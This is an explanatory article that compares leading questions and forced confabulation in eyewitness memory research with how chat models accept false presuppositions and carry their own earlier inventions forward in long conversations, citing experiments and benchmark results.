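# Suggestive questioning and self-generated contamination in long model conversations

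## Leading questions, witness accounts and what a chat model reads

A suggestive question hints at the wanted answer or takes an unproven claim for granted. Psychologists have studied such questions since the first half of the twentieth century, and intensively since the 1970s, because people who answer them can end up reporting, and sometimes believing, details that came from the interviewer or their own guesses. Chat models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related problem. A model produces each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so it can treat a detail it invented in one answer as an established fact in the next.

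Two hypothetical cases show the similarity. In the first, a police officer asks a witness to a break-in what the burglar took. The burglar took nothing, but the witness wants to help and says it was probably a laptop. A week later, the witness retells the story and states as fact that the burglar took a laptop. In the second, a user pastes the minutes of a board meeting into a chat and asks why the finance director resigned, though the minutes mention no resignation. The model answers that the director left after a budget dispute. When the user then asks for a letter to shareholders, the model drafts one that gives the dispute as the reason for the director's departure.

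Each of these questions contains a presupposition, a claim that the question takes for granted. "Where did you park your car?" presupposes that you own a car, and "What did the burglar take?" presupposes a theft. A question can also suggest an answer through its form alone. "He took the laptop, didn't he?" invites a yes. Lawyers and many psychologists call these leading questions, which *Memory* (2005), a book from the US National Academies, defines as "questions whose form or content implies or assumes something about an event". A person can ask one without intending to suggest anything, and the officer in the example may sincerely think that there was a theft.

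The best-known result in people is the misinformation effect, the drop in accuracy of a person's report of an event after they receive misleading information about it. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus established the effect in experiments. Her recent history of the research, *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), dates the first studies to the early 1970s and the name to the late 1980s. The early work tested leading questions. People watched a film of a crash and then answered a question about speed. Those whose question included the word "smashed" were more likely, a week later, to report broken glass that the film never showed. Loftus soon found that another witness's version or a mistaken news story can have the same effect, while accurate information after the event can improve a report.

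The definition refers to a person's report because that is what an interviewer gets. It is harder to establish what the person remembers or believes. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, distinguish recollecting an event from believing that it happened, and review experiments in which suggestion changed the belief but not the recollection. This distinction helps with the comparison to models because a chat model witnessed nothing and has no recollection of the board meeting to distort, but it does give reports, which one can check against the minutes.

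Contamination, the broader term, is content in an account that came from somewhere other than the event or evidence the account is supposed to report. Researchers who study wrongful convictions also use the term. In *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, Gudjonsson (2021) lists contamination as the last of three errors that lead to false confessions. The police first mistake an innocent person for a suspect, then apply coercion, and finally pass details of their own into the suspect's statement. Gudjonsson also stresses that contamination is hard to find or undo once it has entered the central evidence of a case.

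Contamination is self-generated when the speaker supplied the content. Most real answers mix content from the interviewer and the speaker. In the break-in case, the officer supplied the theft and the witness added the laptop. In the chat, the user supplied the resignation and the model added the budget dispute. Memory researchers study the speaker's contribution through forced fabrication, in which an experimenter presses a witness to answer a question about something that never happened. *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* describes the misinformation in such studies as "self-generated by the participant". Self-generated contamination deserves separate attention because a search of the interviewer's words in a transcript would miss details that only the speaker supplied, such as the laptop.

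### Lying, forgetting and plain error

Lying requires an intent to deceive. A householder who invents a stolen laptop for the insurance money is lying, but a witness who guesses at a laptop because an officer asked, and later mistakes the guess for a memory, is not, even if the two sign identical statements. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone produces false memories without trying to deceive. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because a lie may contaminate the liar's own later testimony. Otgaar and colleagues count fabrication, false denial and feigned amnesia as internal influences on memory, and conclude from the available studies that they can cause both forgetting and false memories, much as suggestion from outside does.

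This section does not need to settle whether a model can lie, because the invented budget dispute is the same text in the conversation whatever produced it, and the model has that text to work from in its next answer. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, attributes incorrect answers mostly to missing, incorrect or low-quality context and warns against reading them as attempts to deceive. The lesson is a vendor's teaching material and is not based on any experiment on intent.

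Forgetting leaves something out of an account (an error of omission), while contamination, as used here, adds something to it (an error of commission). Suggestion can cause both. In one experiment that Otgaar and colleagues review, children took three pieces of clothing off a puppet. The experimenters secretly put one piece back on as false proof, then told the children they had removed only two. A significant minority later reported two. The reviewers doubt that these children had forgotten the third piece, and think it more likely that they stopped believing they had removed it or simply did not report it. For a model, the nearest thing to forgetting is losing text when an application shortens the conversation. A model that has lost page three of the minutes may wrongly deny that the board discussed the pension fund, which is an omission, whereas the finance director's resignation is an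 addition.

A model can also make a mistake that neither a suggestion nor an earlier answer caused. Someone asked ChatGPT for the loss function (the formula that training minimises) of YOLOv4, an object-detection system. ChatGPT replied that the original paper did not give one, but it does. The concern in a long conversation is carry-over, where a later answer reuses an error or invention from an earlier one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) defines factual carry-over as a false fact from an earlier response that a later response repeats or treats as true.

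The paper's opening example, from a real conversation, shows that reused content can cause an error even if it was correct where it first appeared. A user asked for code that clusters data with UMAP, and some turns later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over the distance measure from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the t-SNE code. With the earlier answer removed from the conversation, it wrote the code correctly. The same comparison separates the two kinds of mistake in general. If an error remains after the earlier answer is removed, the model would probably have made it anyway, but if the error disappears, the earlier answer contributed to it.

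### How a conversation becomes a context

A chat model answers from two sources. One is the large amount of knowledge that training leaves in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic calls this parametric memory. The other is the context, all the text the model reads before it produces its next answer. Engineers measure the context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest contexts on Claude models hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory. The two serve a similar function, but the context holds the exact words, unlike a person's working memory.

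*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes how a chat program assembles the text a model reads. The program keeps a list of messages, each with content and a role: user for the person, assistant for the model, or system for standing instructions. A template then turns the list into one long sequence of tokens, with short markers to show where each turn starts and whose it is. The template adds a final marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes every reply by continuing the sequence from there. Without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Markers vary between models and can differ even between two built from the same base model.

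The most important fact for contamination is that the program sends the entire history again with every request, because by default the model's side of the connection keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, tells developers to add each response to the list unchanged as an assistant message, followed by the next user message. OpenAI gives the same instruction for its own models. At turn *n* the model therefore receives *n* user messages and *n* − 1 earlier answers. In the boardroom case, the first request contains the minutes and the question about the resignation. The second repeats both and adds the invented dispute and the request for a letter. By the tenth request, the invented dispute has been part of the input nine times.

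Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, which changes little except that a program then needs to send only the new text. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input, because the model has to process it.

A model does not always reread the full conversation. When a long conversation nears the context limit, an application may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Older Claude models lost that text at the next turn, but Anthropic keeps it by default on newer ones, from Claude Opus 4.5 onward in the Opus line. When one of these newer models invents a detail, the reasoning behind it stays in the conversation along with the detail.

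A model's earlier answers are part of its evidence because they are in the input, in the same sequence as the user's document. The markers show which turn a sentence belongs to, but nothing in the format shows whether it came from the minutes, from training or from a guess. A program can't simply leave the answers out, since users refer back to them. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user who had asked for references complains that "the second one is not working", which can't be understood without the answer that contained the list.

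A model answering questions about a document has an advantage over a human witness. A witness's memory of a break-in fades and nobody can replay the event, but the minutes of a meeting stay in the model's context word for word, next to any false claim about them, and the model can consult them again at every turn. If it still gets them wrong, it relied on the wrong text. The model may not have this advantage when a user asks about the world in general and it invents something, because its own earlier answer may be the only text in the context on that point.

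The earlier answers a model reads in a conversation may not be its own. The assistant marker records a role, which anyone who writes the request can fill. Anthropic notes that developers may write earlier assistant messages themselves, and researchers do this to plant a false answer and watch what follows. Huang and colleagues similarly replaced all of a model's earlier answers with unrelated passages of equal length. In one conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", which it described as garbage text, although it had written none of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may give past assistant turns a privileged status. One apology found in a spot check cannot establish that, but it does show a model accepting authorship because of the format.

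### "Suggestibility" comes to language models

Researchers have treated language models somewhat like the subjects of psychology experiments since at least 2023. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 for the illusory truth effect, in which earlier exposure to a statement makes it seem truer later, in the hope that models could stand in for people in research on influence. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) came closer to the misinformation procedure. The experimenters put texts containing a false statement, such as "Water itself is highly toxic", into the context, then asked questions at increasing distance from the statement, the furthest being whether life started in water. Accuracy fell significantly for every model at every distance. This is good evidence that a false statement in the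 context affects answers to related questions, but weaker evidence of a memory error, since a model might reasonably treat the text as the setting of a story and answer within it.

A year later, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) explicitly defined "suggestibility" for models in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*. They objected to calling a model's false output "hallucination" because a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus and a model perceives nothing. They proposed six terms from psychology instead, including source amnesia, confabulation and suggestibility, the last from the psychologist Daniel Schacter's list of the "sins" of memory. They define a model as suggestible when inaccuracies in the user's prompt lead it to include false or misleading information in its response.

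Berberette and colleagues' evidence for this was one conversation. They asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for twice the derivative of 3*x*², and Bard answered correctly. They then asked whether the answer was wrong and gave a mistaken reason for thinking so. Bard withdrew the answer and produced a false one with false steps. The example is clear, but they did not test many questions or compare the result with a neutral request to check the work, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the suggestion. They thought that training on human approval might be responsible, but did not test this. They also recommended giving models some form of source monitoring, which in people means working out whether they saw, heard, read, imagined or said a piece of information themselves, but they did not build a way to do this.

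The larger gap is in the definition, which places the false content in the user's prompt and leaves out content that the model supplied. The same paper includes an example of the latter. Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source for the description. The model named a paper that does not exist and summarised it. They classified this as source amnesia, but it fits the pattern of the burglar and the laptop at least as well, because the request presupposed a source and the model made one up to satisfy it.

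For measurement, it is more useful to define suggestibility as how much answers change with the wording of questions or with pressure when the evidence stays the same. This definition covers the Bard conversation, in which the answer changed although the mathematics did not, and it describes something an experimenter can measure. Researchers still draw the parallel with human witnesses. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) likens children who alter their memories to match an adult's suggestion to models that change an answer after an empty "Are you sure?", since a user would be unlikely to ask again without some doubt.

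This analogy leaves two questions open. The first is how content supplied by the user (the resignation) or by the model (the budget dispute) becomes a premise, a statement that later answers build on without checking it again. Police officers and people who interview children have developed rules for keeping suggestion out of an account, and the second question is which of those rules help when a model is answering. Some of these rules protect a memory that fades, but a pasted document does not fade. A model also allows remedies that are unavailable with human witnesses, such as deleting an earlier answer from the record or putting the question to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier conversation.

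## How a question supplies part of its own answer

A question about a car crash can ask for a speed and describe the crash at the same time. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested whether the description affects the speed people give. Forty-five students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film they wrote an account of it and then answered questions, including one about how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Each of five groups of nine students read a different verb in that question. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The true speeds had much less effect on the estimates. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students rated the crash at 20 miles per hour slightly faster than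 the one at 30.

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. The verb may have changed the memory, so that the students recalled a more violent crash. Or the memory may have stayed the same, and students who could not decide between 30 and 40 mph used the verb to choose. Wording can affect an answer even when there is no memory to change. In a 1973 experiment, people guessed a basketball player's height at about 79 inches when asked "How tall was the basketball player?" and about 69 inches when asked "How short?"

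The second experiment tried to separate the two explanations. One hundred and fifty students watched a film of a crash. Fifty then answered the speed question worded with "smashed", fifty answered it worded with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered ten new questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?", though the film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group with no speed question.

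Students who gave higher speeds were also more likely to report glass, so the verb could have affected their answers about glass through their speed estimates. Loftus and Palmer therefore compared students with similar estimates. "Smashed" still raised the share of yes answers by about 12 percentage points on average. They concluded that the students had merged what they saw with information from the question. The evidence was fairly thin, since it came from one film and nine or ten extra yes answers, and two-thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass.

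### Objects that were never there

"Smashed" exaggerates, but the cars in the film did collide. The next experiments used plainly false presuppositions. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments. In one, 150 students watched a video of an accident. Half of them then answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn". The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. There was no barn in the video. A week later, 17.3% of the first group reported seeing a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

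Loftus then tested whether just mentioning an object was enough to produce false reports, since a student might vaguely remember something about a barn and conclude that there had been one. She showed another 150 students a film in which a car hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions about the same things ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), and a third answered neither kind. A week later, the three groups' average rates of false reports were 29.2%, 15.6% and 8.4%. Presupposing an object therefore produced more false reports than mentioning it. It is less clear whether mentioning an object increased false reports at all, because the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant.

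The averages hide a large difference between items. A man pushed the carriage in the film, but 26% of the students who were asked no suggestive question later reported a woman, so people were already inclined to make that mistake. The false presupposition raised the figure to 54%.

A false presupposition can also distort an answer without appearing in it. Loftus showed students a video in which eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then asked some whether the leader of "the four demonstrators" was male and others whether the leader of "the twelve demonstrators" was male. A week later, those who had read "four" recalled 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those who had read "twelve" recalled 8.9. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from the question, and the difference remained when they were excluded. Searching the later answers for the interviewer's exact number would miss most of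 this contamination.

A single word such as "the" can carry a presupposition. In Loftus (1975), *Eyewitness Testimony*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, 15% of people falsely reported an absent item when they read a question of the form "Did you see the broken headlight?", compared with 7% when the question said "a broken headlight". Those who read "a" also answered "don't know" more often.

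Loftus's explanation was that people construct part of the scene in order to answer. To estimate the car's speed as it passed the barn, a viewer pictures that stretch of road with a barn, then remembers this picture when later asked about a barn. On this account, a presupposition works like an address that tells the listener where in memory to look. The question may strengthen a memory already stored there. In another of the experiments, 53% of students reported a stop sign that was in the film after a question that mentioned it, against 35% after a question that did not. If nothing is stored there, the listener may add the presupposition as new information.

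### Does the memory change, or only the answer?

By the 1980s, most researchers studied the misinformation effect with a standard test. People saw slides of, say, a man with a hammer, read a text that mentioned a screwdriver, and then chose which of the two tools they had seen. Many chose the screwdriver. Some researchers thought the new information had overwritten the memory of the hammer, and others thought the memory survived but couldn't be retrieved.

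In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the results required neither. Someone who never noticed the hammer will pick the only tool they have heard about. Others may remember both tools but, as Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) later put it, trust the experimenter's materials more than their own memories. Both groups give the wrong answer without having lost any memory.

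A made-up example shows why the standard test cannot settle this. Suppose 100 people read about the screwdriver, 100 others read only about "a tool", and 40 in each group remember the hammer. In the second group, the other 60 guess and 30 are right, so 70 people answer correctly. In the misled group, suppose 30 of the other 60 remember the word "screwdriver" and choose it. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, so 55 people answer correctly. The misled group scores lower even though reading about the screwdriver made nobody forget the hammer.

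McCloskey and Zaragoza changed only the final test, replacing the suggested tool with one that nobody had mentioned, so that people chose between the hammer and, for example, a wrench. In the example, the 60 people in each group who have no memory of the hammer now all have to guess, and both groups score 70. The misled group would do worse only if the suggestion had damaged the memory of the hammer or blocked access to it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups and, according to Loftus and Hoffman (1989), concluded that there was no need to assume either effect.

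Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the new test was not sensitive enough. In the example, suppose the suggestion does erase the hammer for 10 of the 40 people who remembered it. If those 10 now guess and 5 are right, the score drops only from 70 to 65, a difference an experiment could easily miss. Loftus and colleagues described an undergraduate thesis that repeated the procedure with a more sensitive test, in which people spread points over several possible tools according to how sure they were. Misled people did worse even on the modified version, but the effect was much smaller than on the standard version. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the original effect came from people who had never stored the right detail.

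Loftus and colleagues also replied that a test offering only a hammer and a wrench can't detect a blended memory. In an earlier study, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When asked to pick its colour from 30 strips, they tended to choose blue or a bluish green. The bluish green is hard to explain if people either keep the original memory or copy the suggestion. McCloskey and Zaragoza answered that people might remember both colours and deliberately compromise. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were very confident in their blended answers, but confidence is weak evidence of how a memory is stored. They also conceded that nobody may ever be able to show whether the original memory survives intact, and suggested studying what people sincerely report.

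That is reasonable advice for psychologists, but the dispute matters in practice. If the original memory survives, a better question might still recover it, but no question can recover a detail the witness never stored.

### Why a helpful listener accepts a presupposition

If a colleague asks whether anyone has fed her cat, her listeners accept without proof that she has one. Linguists use the term "accommodation" for accepting what a speaker takes for granted. Conversation would be very slow without it, and it usually does no harm, because people mostly presuppose things that are true.

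The habit fails when the presupposition is false. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, use the example of someone who asks how old the king of France is. Answering "65" would leave the questioner thinking they both believe France has a king. A helpful listener has to object, which is slightly awkward socially because it exposes the other person's mistake. The form of the question doesn't distinguish this case from the cat example, so the listener has to know, or check, whether the presupposition is true.

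Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether language models do this, using the positions that four German parties had declared before the 2024 European elections. Direct questions ("Is it true that the party is in favour of...?") tested whether a model could identify a party's position correctly. Loaded questions presupposed the opposite of the party's actual position. For example, one asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The researchers asked three models from spring 2024 each question three times in German, and human readers classified the replies to the loaded questions.

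| Model | Accepted the false claim | Unclear | Rejected it | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Ignorance explains only some of these failures. When GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it still rejected the false version all three times in only 53% of cases. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the human habit of sparing the other person embarrassment. They point out that GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no, and the gap was even larger for Mistral. But a simple bias towards yes would produce the same gap, and they did not analyse how the models handled loaded questions with true presuppositions.

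### Does stronger wording raise acceptance?

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five questions about each, with increasingly strong wording. The first was neutral, the second hinted at a belief in the claim, the third treated the claim as established, the fourth asked for an article supporting it, and the fifth demanded one with citations. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, and its judgements matched human ones well on a sample of about 400.

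The models agreed more often with both true and false claims as the wording got stronger. With reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. The average includes the neutral questions, so some of these failures are errors that no presupposition caused. The strongest level demands an article with citations instead of asking a question, so a model may write a one-sided article because the user ordered one. Stronger wording does seem to raise acceptance, but the results at the strongest level probably overstate the effect of the presupposition itself.

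Reasoning before answering helped a little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed 74% of false claims, up from 69%, and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B disputed 58%, up from 45%. Some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards disagreement. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, became 12 points more accurate on false claims but 7 points less accurate on true ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 replies that supported false claims. The model expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In most of those, it then made small errors while gathering support and built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. It invented evidence in about 12% of the 240 replies, almost always when the user had asked for an article. These requests implied that evidence existed, just as the officer's question about the burglary implied a theft.

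### False premises that are harder to see

The claims in these tests appear openly in the question, but *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025), a set of 700 multiple-choice questions, hides the false premise behind another fact. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that this means Rio in 2016, and then notice that no Iranian won that event there. The options are three real wrestlers and "I do not know", which counts as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models tested, chose "I do not know" 46% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 23% of the time, and the three small open models between 5% and 19%.

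A model that answers "I do not know" may lack the fact or may have noticed something wrong with the question. Shafiei and colleagues asked models that chose this answer which they meant, and no model scored above 26% on this second step. The format pushes models towards choosing a name, since no option states that the question is mistaken. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude again scored 46% when it could write its own answer and explanation.

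A user can also be wrong about how to do something. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 requests of this kind. In one, a user whose icing keeps sliding off the cupcakes asks how to thicken it, when the real problem is that the cakes are still warm. Every fact in such a request may be true, so checking for false statements would not reveal the mistake. In *XYBench*'s tests on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and its sister sites, the best models identified the mistake in 60% to 63% of cases, compared with 79% to 90% for human answers. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any model in the other tests.

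The comparison somewhat overstates how well humans do, because Yerukola and colleagues found these questions by searching for threads in which somebody had already pointed out that the user was asking about the wrong problem. They also showed models two replies side by side, one that answered the literal request and one that dealt with the real problem. The models picked the second in 56% to 84% of cases, although their own replies mostly addressed the literal request. Models can often recognise a better reply than the one they produce, which is some reason to have them check a question's premises as a separate step before they answer.

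### Weak memories and missing knowledge

When a witness remembers little, the question can supply the missing detail. Much of McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument depends on people who never stored the hammer in memory and so remembered nothing that contradicted the screwdriver. Dodd, a psychologist who followed up Loftus's work, was most interested in presuppositions that might be true but that the listener cannot check, because people are then likely to treat them as fact. A barn beside a country road fits that description. Someone who watched the road carefully might object, but most viewers had no reason to.

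Missing knowledge has a similar effect on a model. When GPT-4o consistently got the party's position wrong in the direct questions, it accepted the false presupposition all three times in 85% of cases. When its direct answers were mixed, and an uncertain reply would have been justified, the most common outcome was still acceptance all three times. Knowledge protected the two smaller models less. Mistral often accepted the false presupposition even when it had answered every direct question correctly, and Llama tended to give vague replies however it had answered the direct questions.

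The evidence on models is cleaner than the evidence on people in one respect, because a conversation does not alter a model's weights and so a loaded question cannot overwrite what the model learned in training. The direct questions about German parties serve roughly the purpose McCloskey and Zaragoza intended for their modified test, since they show whether the model has the knowledge when nobody suggests the wrong answer. GPT-4o often had the knowledge but accepted the false claim anyway. In such cases, asking a neutral question in a new conversation could recover the right answer, but this would be little use if the model had never learned the fact.

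The percentages for people and models measure different things. Loftus asked people a suggestive question, then asked a neutral one a week later and counted how many reported a barn. The tests on models score the reply to the suggestive question itself. They also make the model rely on what it learned in training, whereas a model asked why the finance director resigned can consult the minutes.

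## How witnesses come to believe answers they made up

Loftus's question mentioned the barn, but when an officer asks what a burglar took, the witness has to think of the laptop. Maria Zaragoza, McCloskey's co-author in the dispute over the hammer and the screwdriver, later studied such invented answers with the psychologist Jennifer Ackil. Their procedure is called forced fabrication or forced confabulation.

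*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes Ackil and Zaragoza's first experiment, from 1998. Children and college students watched nine minutes of a film, then answered questions, some about things that were not in the film. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while a control group answered only when certain.

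In experiments like this, witnesses often protest that they didn't see what the interviewer is asking about. The interviewer keeps asking for a best guess until the witness gives a relevant answer, but never suggests one. The witness therefore makes up the false detail, and knows at the time that it is a guess.

The memory test usually follows a week later. Ackil and Zaragoza asked people whether they remembered discussing a detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film. Both questions are needed because someone can correctly remember talking about a stolen laptop without claiming to have seen one. An answer counts as a false memory only if the person claims to have seen the invented detail.

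People did claim this, and children aged six to ten did so considerably more than college students. A 2014 experiment by Otgaar and others found the effect in children aged six to eight, but not in those aged ten to twelve or in students.

### When the interviewer confirms a guess

Witnesses may look to the interviewer for a sign that they guessed right. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, tested what happens when they get one. Adults watched a video and then had to make up answers in face-to-face interviews. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and responded to the rest with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people had false memories of things they had knowingly made up, and more of them when the interviewer had confirmed the answer. They were also more confident in their false memories of confirmed answers, and more likely to report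 those answers freely one to two months later.

This comparison isolates the effect of feedback well, since people heard a question and invented an answer in both cases and only the interviewer's reply differed. Riesthuis and colleagues found three more studies of confirmatory feedback. They could calculate an effect size for only one of the four, so there is no reliable average, but the results are in the same direction. In one of these studies, Hanba and Zaragoza (2007) interviewed people repeatedly. In the later interview, people who had received confirmatory feedback repeated their inventions more often, produced them faster and expressed less doubt, so they would have seemed confident to an officer who heard only that interview.

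Some of the extra confidence is reasonable. Participants could assume that the interviewer knew the video, and being told that a guess is right is normally a good reason to believe it. But participants went on to report that they had seen what they guessed, which the interviewer's confirmation gave them no reason to believe.

### Inventing a whole event

In 2008, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza tested whether people would come to remember an entire event they had invented, rather than just a detail they had guessed about a real scene, such as someone's hat. In their video, a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance, fell and knocked food off the table, and the camp leader scolded her. The interviewer falsely told participants that a prank had caused the fall, then pressed them to say what the prank was, who played it and how.

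Participants resisted strongly. A week later, they took a recognition test, in which they judged whether particular things had been in the video. The experimenters had warned some of them that the interview included questions about things that never happened. Among those warned, people who had invented a prank did not differ significantly from a control group. When asked to recall the video freely after eight weeks, participants reported their invented events nearly half the time, including some participants who had correctly and publicly rejected the same events at one week. The effect appeared whether or not they had been warned.

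The longer delay is the more likely cause, although the test had also changed from recognition to free recall. The evidence for delay comes from a 2013 follow-up, in which Chrobak and Zaragoza found false memories of invented events after six weeks, with free recall in one experiment and a recognition test in another. False memories of single details often appear after only a week.

An early check has limited value because a witness who correctly withdraws an invented event after a week may still report it as fact two months later.

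### How large is the effect?

Riesthuis and colleagues looked for all studies of this kind published between 1998 and January 2022. They found 19 and obtained enough data from 12, which gave 25 estimates of the effect from 1,387 participants. They expressed each estimate as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average numbers of false memories under the two conditions, and *SD* measures how much that number varies between individuals. The average *g* was 0.61, which means a random person from the forced group has about a two-in-three chance of reporting more invented details than a random person from the control group.

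The estimates varied widely. Riesthuis and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.84 and 2.05. Some of this variation arises because the researchers compared different things.

| Comparison | Estimates | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced answers and a control | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
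| Forced and voluntary guesses | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| Different items, same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Different groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| Children | 6 | 0.76 | −0.01 to 1.53 |
| Adults | 19 | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.97 |

The largest average, 1.12, comes from studies that compared details people had to invent with false details that first appeared in the final test. This comparison mixes two influences, because people had both heard a question about the invented details and made up an answer. Two of the studies also included people who heard the questions but did not have to answer. These people later gave more false answers to those questions than to new ones about things that never happened. Part of the 1.12 is therefore probably an ordinary misinformation effect, like the one Loftus produced with the barn.

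Comparing separate groups should help isolate the effect of forcing. Riesthuis and colleagues saw no sign of an effect in those studies, since the average of 0.32 is not statistically significant. But half of the 18 estimates compare forced guesses with voluntary ones, which pulls the average down, so the result is weak evidence that forcing has no effect.

The average effect for children is not statistically significant, but it is higher than the average for adults and is based on only three studies. Riesthuis and colleagues could not obtain the data from the 1998 experiment, in which children were more susceptible. They found no sign of publication bias, though the seven studies without usable data could have changed the averages. There is good evidence that adults pressed to answer such questions can later report their inventions as fact. It is less clear how much inventing the answer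 adds to the effect of hearing the question, and whether children are at greater risk.

### Forced guesses and voluntary ones

The negative average in the table comes from experiments by the psychologist Kathy Pezdek and others, in which the comparison group could answer "I don't know". Gombos, Pezdek and Haymond (2011), in *Forced confabulation affects memory sensitivity as well as response bias*, used the same approach. In that study, 102 students watched a five-minute video of a carjacking, then answered 14 questions about things in the video and 6 about things that were not in it, such as the logo on the carjacker's plain shirt. One group had to answer every question, while the other could say "I don't know".

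The pressure did produce some true information. On the questions that had a correct answer, the forced group was right 49% of the time and wrong 51% of the time. The other group was right 28% of the time, wrong 33% of the time and chose "I don't know" 39% of the time. In both groups, close to half of the answers other than "I don't know" were correct. An officer who presses a reluctant witness might therefore get more true details, but also almost as many additional false ones, without knowing which are true.

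A week later, the students took a yes/no test that included their own earlier answers and common answers from participants in a previous study. They accepted their own wrong answers 39% of the time and other people's wrong answers 26% of the time. Gombos and colleagues concluded that speculating about an event harms later memory of it. But people do not choose wrong answers at random. Someone who said the carjacker's shoes were black may already have had a vague impression of black shoes, and might have accepted "black" a week later even if they had never said it.

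Gombos and colleagues also separated two reasons why someone might accept a false detail, a general readiness to say yes and a poor ability to tell true details from false ones. The forced group was more ready to say yes and worse at telling the details apart, so the researchers concluded that forcing people to guess can change their memory. This does not quite follow, because they analysed only the questions that each person had initially answered, and the forced group had answered many that the other group would have skipped. As they acknowledge, forced answers came from weaker memories on average, which could explain the difference even if guessing changed nothing.

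When asked about things that were not in the video, people were more likely to stand by answers they had invented voluntarily than answers they had been forced to invent. This is probably because someone who names a logo despite being free to say "I don't know" often believes there was one. Riesthuis and colleagues object that Pezdek's earlier comparisons excluded many people who had used the option and invented nothing. These people show what the option prevents. Allowing "I don't know" stops some inventions, but the ones that remain may be especially persistent.

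### Is an invention worse than a suggestion?

Whether a witness's own invention is more harmful than an interviewer's suggestion depends on how the memory is tested. *Forced fabrication versus interviewer suggestions* (Ackil and Zaragoza, 2011) compared the two after delays of one or two weeks, with or without a warning before the test. When people had to identify where a detail came from, suggestions produced more false memories than forced inventions did, provided that people had openly resisted inventing and had received the warning. But when people told the story in their own words, inventions they had openly resisted making appeared more often than suggestions, even after a warning.

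One possible reason is that people remember resisting. Being asked on a test where "laptop" came from may remind them of the argument with the interviewer. Retelling the whole story doesn't prompt that memory, and a detail they worked to produce may come to mind easily.

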